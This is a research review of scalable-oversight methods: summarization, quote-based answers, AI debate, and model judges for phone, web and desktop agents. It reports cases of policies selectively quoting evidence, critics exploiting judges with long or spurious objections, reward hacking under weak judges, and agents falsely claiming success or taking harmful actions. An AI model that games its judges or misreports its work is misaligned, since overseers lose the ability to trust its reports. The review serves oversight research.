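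For each of 40 popular books from 2020, two people read the book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5, but the human summaries were much better on average. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level, as one would expect if errors accumulate. The model's highest-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* begins with the 2008 election and omits his childhood, marriage and campaign, which the best human summary describes.

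Training on the higher levels didn't help. A model trained only on the opening pieces of each book and their combined summary did about as well as models trained on all levels. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they found that raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they read were less coherent.

The design rewarded each lower-level summary only for how well it covered its own text. If the reward had also depended on the ratings of later summaries, the model could have earned more reward by leaving out whatever made those summaries harder to write. The researchers would have preferred to let raters consult the book when the summaries were confusing, but their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Summaries of a web agent's steps raise similar problems.

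### Quotes that the model selects

A quote is harder to get wrong than a summary. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and trained it to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model could save a passage as a reference only if the passage appeared on the page. After browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had saved.

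Raters took about ten minutes to compare two answers, each with its references, and did not have to do their own research. They checked whether each claim was common knowledge or had support from a reliable reference, then chose the more useful answer. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. The reward model received the same answers and references as the raters, but the policy had seen pages that neither the raters nor the reward model saw.

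This procedure tests whether the quotes support the answer, which is easier than testing whether the answer is true. Suppose eight of ten studies of a herbal remedy find no effect and two find a benefit. An answer that quotes only the two that found a benefit has support for every claim. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards quotes that raters will find convincing, even if those quotes don't fairly represent the evidence. A policy could produce the deceptive inflation seen with software agents without making any false statements.

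The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest predicted rating. Raters preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed the references and asked new raters to use a search engine to check any claims that weren't obvious. This tests accuracy more directly, but many Reddit answers were easier to beat because they were short or careless. Neither comparison measures how often the selected quotes misrepresented the evidence.

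The model showed some signs of selective quoting. When asked whether people succeed if they dream of something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true and cited an unreliable source. In a small test with conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, it seemed to give inaccurate answers more often when the question assumed the false belief than when the question was neutral or sceptical.

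The quotes were also trustworthy only because the model could not change the web. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model able to submit forms could edit Wikipedia and then quote its own edit. They suggest debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides, as one remedy for selective quoting.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to supervise models that know more than their judge. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. The proposal relies on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

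"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels that were not black. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing such pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, wrong digit can change | Debate, wrong digit fixed at the start |
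|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages are the judge's accuracy. With random pixels the judge chooses among ten digits, but in the last column it chooses between the two that the debaters named. The narrower choice helps the judge less than it seems, because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a success only if the correct digit won all nine. In the middle column, the judge chooses among all ten digits, and any wrong choice counts as a win for the dishonest debater. This is the closest match to the random-pixel test, and with six pixels its gain over random pixels is 15 points, compared with 29.5 in the last column. Accuracy is so much higher in the last column because the dishonest debater must keep to one wrong digit and can't switch to whichever digit suits the pixels revealed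 so far.

The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge while doing so, so the results reflect nearly perfect play. Models that had to learn to debate from experience might do worse.

Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. The honest debater could have refuted a false claim of an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels that were not black.

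### Ending with something the judge can check

A dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them. Irving and colleagues explain why this matters using the example of a coin that the judge never sees. If one debater says heads and the other says tails, the judge cannot tell who is right, however long they argue.

A small amount of real evidence can support a long argument. In another version of their game, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and describe it to a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice says that one pixel is green and part of the cat's eye. If it isn't green, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can assume it is green. Bob might instead claim that the green patch is a blade of grass, but then Alice can ask why there is no green above or below it. In informal games, the researchers found it extremely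 difficult to lie, but they did not run a formal experiment.

The theory behind debate works similarly. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below a million, with separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in two and gives a count for each part. After about 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, and the judge only has to test that number.

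A judge limited to polynomial-time calculations can check one model's proof for any problem in the class NP. With a debate of polynomial length, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which is believed to be much larger than NP. This assumes perfect debaters, because Alice's false count survives if Bob can't tell which half is wrong. It also assumes that the judge makes the final check correctly.

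### Descriptions of an image

In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two vision-language models answer a question about an image. If they disagree, each describes the image and argues for its own answer for two rounds. The judge is a language model that accepts only text, so it cannot see the image. It reads the question, the descriptions and the arguments, then chooses an answer. Its instructions are to rate each debater's points for relevance, plausibility and detail, and to check that they match that debater's own description.

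The debaters were four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The benchmarks included yes-or-no questions about pictures (MME), college-level problems (MMMU) and mathematics with diagrams (MathVista). The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends its answer and the judge asks it questions. The table shows accuracy on questions where the model disagreed with another model.

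| Model | Judge's verdict after debate | Judge's verdict after consultancy | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| Molmo-D | 58.7% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Molmo-O | 59.3% | 46.5% | 30.7% |

The judge's verdicts were more accurate than any of the models alone. With the strongest debater, Qwen2.5-VL, debate was only 0.6 points better than consultancy, but it had a clearer advantage with the other three. As consultants, those three convinced the judge much more often than they were right, while in debates their win rates were closer to their accuracy.

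This judge could not see the images, but it was probably stronger than the debaters otherwise. It had 32 billion parameters and had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. An accurate description turns a diagram problem into a text problem, which the judge may have solved on its own. Separating this from the effect of the arguments would require a judge that read both descriptions without a debate, and the main comparison doesn't include one.

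The researchers then extracted the reasoning from each verdict, paired it with the image and the question, and trained two models that do see images to produce it. The table gives accuracy on question sets left out of the training data.

| Model and training | MMMU | MME | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no further training | 33.5% | 69.1% | 33.7% | 45.3% |
| Consultancy verdicts | 33.3% | 59.3% | 37.6% | 43.4% |
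| Debate verdicts | 36.6% | 75.4% | 44.4% | 52.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, no further training | 46.4% | 74.6% | 68.5% | 63.2% |
| Consultancy verdicts | 47.7% | 80.3% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| Debate verdicts | 51.1% | 82.1% | 69.4% | 67.5% |

Both models improved on all three sets after training on debate verdicts, even though roughly 40% of those verdicts were wrong. They may have learned mainly to reason before answering. Some of the gain may come from Qwen2.5-VL, whose arguments influenced many verdicts. After training, LLaVA-OneVision came within a point of Qwen2.5-VL's scores on MME (82.9%) and MathVista (70.3%). Training directly on Qwen2.5-VL's answers might have worked as well on those two sets, but the results don't include that comparison. Such training would be less likely to produce LLaVA-OneVision's MMMU score, which is higher than Qwen2.5-VL's 46.8%.

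Unlike pixels, a debater's description of an image can be false. If one debater describes a red traffic light and the other a green one, the judge can check each description only against that debater's other statements. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model can mislead the judge with an invented description, and they suggest giving the judge partial access to the image. Their debaters were not trained on the judge's verdicts. Rewarding debaters for winning could make consistent but false descriptions more common, because neither debater can prove to the judge what the image contains.

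### Reading the article directly

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions. For three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. They could quote from it, and a tool confirmed that each quote was genuine. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

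On these questions, every judge did best when it read the article. For the three stronger judges, debate came second, ahead of consultancy and answering without the article. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than when answering without the article.

Two debaters with genuine quotes therefore helped the judge less than the source did. A judge who can read the source should do so, but debate can still be useful for the sources it is meant for, which are too long or too difficult for the judge.

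In the other six sets, the judge had the same material as the debaters, including the images in one set. Debate still did better than consultancy, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. As judges, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, Gemma 7B did worse, and the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro could be due to chance. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself on the text questions, debate lowered its accuracy. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference.

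The consultant in these tests had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues also tested cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the article questions, it chose correctly 88% of the time. A judge that always agreed with it would be 88% accurate, but training on those verdicts would reinforce all of the model's mistakes. Consultancy convinced judges about as easily when the model was wrong as when it was right, while judges who saw a debate accepted fewer correct answers but noticed far more of the wrong ones.

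### Hidden sources and weaker judges

A judge can lack information or ability, and tests of judges who lack information may not apply to judges who lack ability. Most of the 2026 studies test ability. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge is a weaker model that can read the whole problem and the proposed answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people without expertise in the topic. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that can see the image they are asked about.

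| Study | Source material hidden from the judge | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The book, above the lowest level | People |
| Nakano and colleagues | Web pages, except for selected quotes | People |
| Irving and colleagues | All but 4 or 6 pixels | Small classifier |
| Adhikari and Lapata | The image | Larger model without vision |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, article questions | The article, except for genuine quotes | Same model or a weaker one |
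| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, other questions | None | Same model or a weaker one |
| Elasky and colleagues | None | Weaker model |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | None | Weaker model |
| Carro and colleagues | None | Non-experts or weaker models |
| Cai and colleagues | None | 14 models of varying strength |

Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier reading tests, debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage. Some of the benefit probably came from giving the judge evidence it lacked, which wouldn't help a judge that has the evidence but can't evaluate it.

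### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues had one model solve programming tasks and visual logic puzzles whose correct results are known, and had another copy of it, the critic, decide whether each solution was right. The critic was free to agree, so neither copy had to defend a position it considered wrong. A weaker model then judged the solution. The table shows how much the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, changed compared with consultancy.

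| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Change in F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A critic can give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

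The researchers conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither did in the other two, so it is impossible to tell which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This agrees with the 2024 result on extra rounds. Rebuttals could still be useful in training, where a critic might otherwise learn to make objections that nobody answers.

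### Training against a weaker judge

The 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues used debate in training. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the final answers were correct. In ordinary training, the judge's approval was the reward. In debate training, the solver model also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. If six of eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

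With ordinary training, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became a less reliable guide to whether the answers were correct. With debate, the verdicts stayed about as reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
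| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers, but the gain is only about two points. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because without known answers nobody could tell when to stop training. Part of this stability may come from slower learning, which would also delay reward hacking. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, though.

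The critic could also exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless researchers restrict the players. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

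### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might accept whatever fits their existing beliefs. Carro and colleagues tested this with statements about ten scientific and technical topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

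| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People voting in groups, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The votes in the third row were weighted. Debate improved people's accuracy, but guessing would be right half the time, so judgments that are 57.6% accurate are still a weak basis for training a model. It is also unclear how far the correction extends. When the second question was about a related statement, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could be chance.

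The title overstates the difference between people and models. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite significant. Both models started at about 85%, so they had much less to correct than the human participants. In most other settings, model judges showed no comparable gain, and in some they got worse. A developer who replaces human judges with weaker models therefore can't assume that debate will help the models as much as it helps people.

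### Explanations that mislead judges who can see

Persuasive text can still sway a judge that sees the image. Cai and colleagues gave 14 vision-language models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They then repeated the test, adding only an explanation that supported the answer.

| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
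|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, but on average they had no more effect than a plain justification. The judges accepted more of both the wrong and the correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points and doesn't reflect most of the change in their judgments.

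Signal detection theory separates how well a judge distinguishes right from wrong answers from how willing it is to accept any answer. Let w and v be the shares of wrong and correct answers that the judge rejects, and let z convert a share into the matching point on a normal curve. Then

d′ = z(w) − z(v) and c = ½(z(w) + z(v)).

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater willingness to accept. On the averages in the table, a plain justification raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61, but it lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers' calculations for individual judges also showed a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discrimination.

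Judges were slightly less likely to accept an answer when the explanation was generic text that didn't address the question, and much less likely when it was taken from another question. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation.

Persuasive arguments led the judges to make more mistakes even on easy questions. On a set of questions that the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, these arguments reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

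Even genuine visual evidence could mislead judges. In a test with 12 judges, the researchers drew a red box around the object that the proposed answer named. The object was always in the image, even when it was the wrong answer. Judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 57.5% when they saw a justification without the box, and 50.3% when they saw both. Authentic visual evidence is therefore not enough to keep judges from being misled when only one side chooses what to point out. This study had no opposing debater, so it doesn't show whether a critic would have corrected the effect.

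Judges rejected more wrong answers on average when told to be conservative or to answer the question themselves before judging, but the effect varied by model. The instruction to be conservative raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0 point.

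## Phone and web agents judged from screenshots, page text or final state

At each step, an agent that operates a phone or a web browser receives a rendering of the screen, writes out its reasoning and chooses an action, such as tapping a button or typing a word. A full recording of a run is often too long for a judge to use, so whoever sets up the judge has to choose what the judge sees.

| Form of the record | What it contains | What it can leave out |
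|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | The visible part of the screen at each step | Content off screen, hidden settings |
| Accessibility tree | A text outline of the screen, listing its buttons, labels and fields | Pictures and layout |
| Caption or summary | Another model's description of a screen or of the changes between screens | Whatever that model omitted or misread |
| The agent's own account | Its reasoning and its final message | Whatever the agent misunderstood or misreported |
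| Final state | Files, databases and settings after the run | Attempts that changed nothing, and how changes came about |

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a run where these forms of evidence would lead to different verdicts. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart, told the user it had found the cereal, and stopped. The language model judging the run concluded that the agent had bought the cereal, but the shop's order records would have shown no purchase.

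### Changing only the view

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs from agents built on four language models. The tasks came from five benchmarks and included shopping, posting on forums and office administration. Experts labelled each run as a success or a failure. When a second expert labelled part of the data, the two agreed 89.3% of the time.

The main measure was precision, the share of runs accepted by the judge that had succeeded. Precision matters in training because every failed run the judge accepts becomes an example to imitate.

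In one experiment, GPT-4o mini judged each run from the agent's actions, its reasoning and the final page. The researchers varied only how the final page was represented. The model judged whether the agent had succeeded and whether it had repeated actions without making progress.

| View of the final page | Precision | Successful runs accepted | Repetitive runs noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text outline and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% | 16.8% |
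| Text outline | 61.5% | 86.1% | 46.4% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 59.1% |

Precision varied by less than four points. A judge that never saw the page did almost as well as the others, so its verdicts must have depended mostly on the agent's actions and reasoning. Adding the text outline to the screenshot lowered precision, and Lù and colleagues suggest the extra information distracted the judge. The last column fits this explanation. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, but the judge noticed it three times as often without seeing the page as with a screenshot.

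The best view also depended on the model. GPT-4o's precision was higher with the text outline (69.8%) than with the screenshot (68.1%), but GPT-4o mini's was higher with the screenshot.

A judge design from earlier research, run on GPT-4o, had almost the same precision with the final screenshot (67.6%) as with a caption of it (67.7%).

A judge that read summaries of the whole run did much worse, with a precision of 52.5%. In this design, called NNetNav, one model describes how each page differs from the one before, and the judge rates the run from these descriptions. As with summaries of books, the judge can't recover a detail that the summarising model left out. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, so comparing it with the GPT-4o mini results mixes the effect of the view with that of the model. But Llama 3.3 70B had a precision of 67.7% when it used the researchers' own prompt and the text outline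 of the final page, so the model alone is unlikely to explain the low score, although the prompts and rating scales also differed.

### Believing the agent's account

Some of the judges' errors came from trusting the agents' reasoning. A user asked one agent to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it was the one in the second row. The judge had no screenshot and accepted the claim. Another agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning and marked the run as a success.

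These records include the agent's own words, unlike the logs in the theory of hidden errors. But nobody had trained these agents to persuade the judge, and in the first case the agent had simply misread the page.

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of successful runs. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it. On the benchmark WebArena, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 25.6% according to the rules, 50.0% according to the GPT-4o judge and 42.3% according to the experts. The agent's persuasive reasoning doesn't affect a fixed rule, but the rule can miss any success its author didn't anticipate.

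### One screenshot or the whole run

On phones, seeing more of the run helped the judge considerably. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, introduced MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 runs in 59 Android apps. Two to four people labelled each run, and about half the runs succeeded. The researchers gave the same simple judge either the final screenshot or up to 48 screenshots from the run.

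| Judge model | Accuracy with the final screenshot | Accuracy with up to 48 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 86.0% |

Only 12 of the runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the judge in the second column nearly always saw every step. The images were small, at most 600 pixels on the longer side. Twelve larger screenshots worked about as well as 48 small ones. When the researchers raised the limit to 192 screenshots and shrank each image to keep the total number of pixels the same, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to 86.7%. The loss must have come mainly from the lower resolution, because almost no run had more steps to show.

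Adding text outlines to three full-size screenshots changed accuracy little, from 87.3% to 86.9% for GPT-5-mini and from 84.0% to 84.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Adding the agent's reasoning instead raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.6 points and left Qwen's unchanged.

Outlines probably add little to screenshots because the two show much of the same content, not because outlines contain little information. Another judge design in the study, which works mainly from the text of each screen and the list of actions, was 88.2% accurate with GPT-5-mini.

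### Successes that the last screen doesn't show

Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of five existing judge designs got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge model, there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were successful runs that the judges had marked as failures.

The most common cause, with 12 runs, was that judges relied too heavily on the final screenshot, which the researchers call last-frame anchoring. In one run, the agent created a subfolder as asked and then moved to another screen, and the judges decided it had failed.

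The researchers propose showing judges more screenshots to reduce this problem, and their accuracy figures support that. But three of the five designs already received evidence from the whole run. At least four designs misjudged each of the 12 runs, so at least two of those three did too. Judges can therefore have the earlier evidence and still give it too little weight.

In another seven runs, the agent made an invisible state change, one that no screenshot showed. One agent added songs to a playing queue through a menu but never opened the queue. More screenshots of the same run would not show the songs, but a judge that could open the queue would see them.

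The judges also made the opposite error. An agent typed the right text and file name for a note but never saved it. The judges saw the text on the screen and accepted the run.

Judges based on Qwen2.5-VL-72B erred differently. Of the 78 runs that at least four designs got wrong, 71 were failures that the judges accepted. Many of these errors weren't caused by missing evidence, so a better view of the run can't correct them. For example, judges accepted a run that found a parking lot, overlooking that the user had asked for the nearest one.

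### Training an agent on the verdicts

Wang and colleagues then used judges to provide the reward for training UI-TARS-7B, an open model that operates screens, with GRPO on the easier tasks of the AndroidWorld benchmark. They trained four versions that differed only in the source of the reward. Three used a model as the judge (GPT-5-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B or the newer GPT-5.2), and the fourth used AndroidWorld's rule-based checker, which inspects the state of the device.

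| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Precision | Agent's success on easy tasks | Agent's success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate judges produced better agents. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 rejected more successes and Qwen accepted more failures. Wang and colleagues suggest that accepting failures does more harm, because it directly rewards the wrong behaviour. Training used eight attempts per task. If two succeed and the judge accepts both and one failure, a third of the reinforced attempts are failures.

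The evidence for this difference is weak. The table gives each agent's best score during training. By the end, the agents trained with GPT-5.2 and Qwen both scored 25.9% on the full set of tasks.

All three language models received the same kind of view, so the experiment compares judge models and provides little evidence about the effect of different views. The checker had a different view, but it was also the final test, so an agent trained on its verdicts was trained on the same criteria used to score it. The 54.6% is therefore best treated as an upper limit. The experiment also covered only one environment.

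### The record of the run and the state it leaves

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) compared views directly in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. They kept the judge model and the definition of harm the same and varied only the evidence the judge saw. Their judges looked for harm instead of success.

- The record judge received the task, the agent's actions and its final message. For one set of runs, it also had a caption of the last screen.
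- The state judge could inspect the files, settings and data left after the run, but not change them. It never saw the record.
- The combined judge had the record and the same means of inspection.

The runs came from three sources. Two were environments, one with a file system and one with a web browser, where the researchers gave agents harmful tasks. The third was OS-Harm, a set of 150 desktop runs that people had labelled harmful or harmless. The table shows how many real harms the first two judges caught.

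| Source of the runs | Harms | Caught from both | State only | Record only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| All | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The state judge caught 78% of the harms and the record judge caught 60%. Together they caught 86%, counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it.

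Some harms look routine in the record. One agent replaced a user's saved payment card with a different card, but the record showed only that it had saved a card. Ten other harms were caught only from the record, and in eight of them the agent obeyed a harmful instruction without changing anything. A judge that sees only the final state can't tell a deleted file from one that never existed.

The state judge's large lead depends on which runs are used. In the file system and the browser, the researchers confirmed each harm by inspecting what the agent had left behind, which favours a judge that does the same. OS-Harm's labellers worked from the record, and there the record judge did slightly better than the state judge, with 67% against 64%.

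### Why one judge with both views did worse than two

Across all three sources, the combined judge caught 102 of the 127 harms, three more than the state judge. The two separate judges taken together caught 109. The paper's abstract says the combined judge missed more harms than the state judge, but by the paper's own counts this was true only in the browser.

Setia and colleagues attribute the gap to how little the combined judge investigated. On the OS-Harm runs, the state judge made an average of 24.1 tool calls per run and the combined judge made 12.6, although both had the same tools and limits. Counting only the calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 18.5 and 7.4. Already having an account of what happened apparently makes a judge less likely to check it. In one browser run, the state judge found the harm, while the combined judge reported none, although it could have found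 the harm in the same way.

The judges differed much more clearly in effort than in results. The two separate judges caught only one more harm than the combined judge in the file system, one more in the browser and five more on OS-Harm. The combined judge caught two harms that both separate judges missed. One was a deletion, where the record showed the command and the state showed that the file was gone.

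Flagging a run whenever either judge objects can also raise more false alarms. OS-Harm included 86 harmless runs.

| Judge | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Record | 6 |
| State | 14 |
| Combined | 14 |
| Either the record judge or the state judge | 15 |

The two separate judges therefore raised only one more false alarm than the combined judge, but more than twice as many as the record judge alone. Some of the state judge's alarms that were counted as false may have been correct, since people who labelled runs from the record could have missed harm visible only in the state.

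In the browser, the state judge raised no false alarms, but it gave no verdict on 26 of the 53 runs without harm.

Disagreement between the judges can also show which runs a person should review. The judges disagreed on 24 of 147 OS-Harm runs. If a person decided those, 15% of the remaining verdicts would be wrong, compared with 20% if the system flagged every run that either judge considered harmful.

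The record includes the wording of the task, which can influence a judge even when it doesn't change what the agent does. Setia and colleagues varied how the task was framed while keeping the agent's commands and their results identical. Some framing seemed to make the record judge less likely to report harm, but the test was too small for this effect to be statistically significant. The state judge was not given the framing, and its verdicts did not change.

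### Judges that inspect the result

Inspection can also help a judge decide whether an agent completed its task. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 runs of 155 tasks. The tasks involved searching the web, managing files and databases, and editing documents, spreadsheets and slides. For all tasks except web searches, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state for the judge to explore.

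The table shows the judges' F1 scores.

| Judge model | Record only | Record and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest among the judges without inspection, at 75.1. Inspection let DeepSeek-V3.2 overtake it, though DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored ten points lower when both had only the record.

The gain depended on the task. GPT-5-mini gained 31 points on slides but less than 2 on databases. A list of mouse clicks shows little about how a slide looks, while a list of database commands may already show most of what changed. On a smaller set of tasks, inspection lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's file management score from 69.8 to 62.7.

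These results are compatible with those of Setia and colleagues, whose combined judge also caught more than the record judge. A judge with the record may stop looking too soon. AJ-Bench's instructions for office tasks required at least two checks before a verdict, and scores rose when the researchers allowed more rounds of inspection.

As in the earlier studies, the best form of evidence depended on what was being judged. Judges did best with screenshots for documents and with screenshots plus text outlines for spreadsheets. For slides, the outline alone worked about as well as the combination.

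Most of the remaining errors came from misinterpreting evidence rather than failing to look for it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, misreading what the tools returned or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence caused between 78% and 100% of errors, depending on the type of task. In one task, an agent had to move every file with duplicate content to a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files and found the remaining copies, but still accepted the run because it considered the agent's interpretation reasonable.

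### What inspection costs

Shi and colleagues say these judges cost substantially more, and they tested most models only without inspection. Each run with office software needed its own cloud machine. They also left out tasks whose final state they couldn't reproduce reliably, so the method may be harder to apply to websites that change from day to day.

Setia and colleagues measured the time and cost of judging runs on OS-Harm. With a DeepSeek model, the state judge took about two and a half minutes and cost 3.6 cents per run, while the combined judge took one and a half minutes and cost 2.1 cents. With GPT-4.1, the state judge cost 51 cents per run. Using separate state and record judges adds the cost of the record judge.

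They therefore don't recommend the state judge for continuous monitoring. They suggest running it once over a set of test tasks to find harms that the existing automatic checks miss, then writing new checks for those harms. The new checks would cost very little to run.

### Finding the evidence in a long run

When an agent works for hours on a program or a research project, its record can be too long to check in full. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) organise such records without replacing them with a summary. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, works on software projects in three steps.

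1. A program divides the record into small pieces, such as a paragraph of the agent's answer or a command with its result. Each piece keeps its original text and its position in the record.
2. The program groups the pieces that belong together, for example a user's request, the actions the agent took and what it reported back. It also links related groups.
3. A language model, the monitor, reads these groups, looks for decisions that a person should check, and cites the pieces that support its findings.

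The first two steps use no language model, so no model can misdescribe the evidence before the monitor sees it. The program could still group pieces of evidence incorrectly or miss a link between them.

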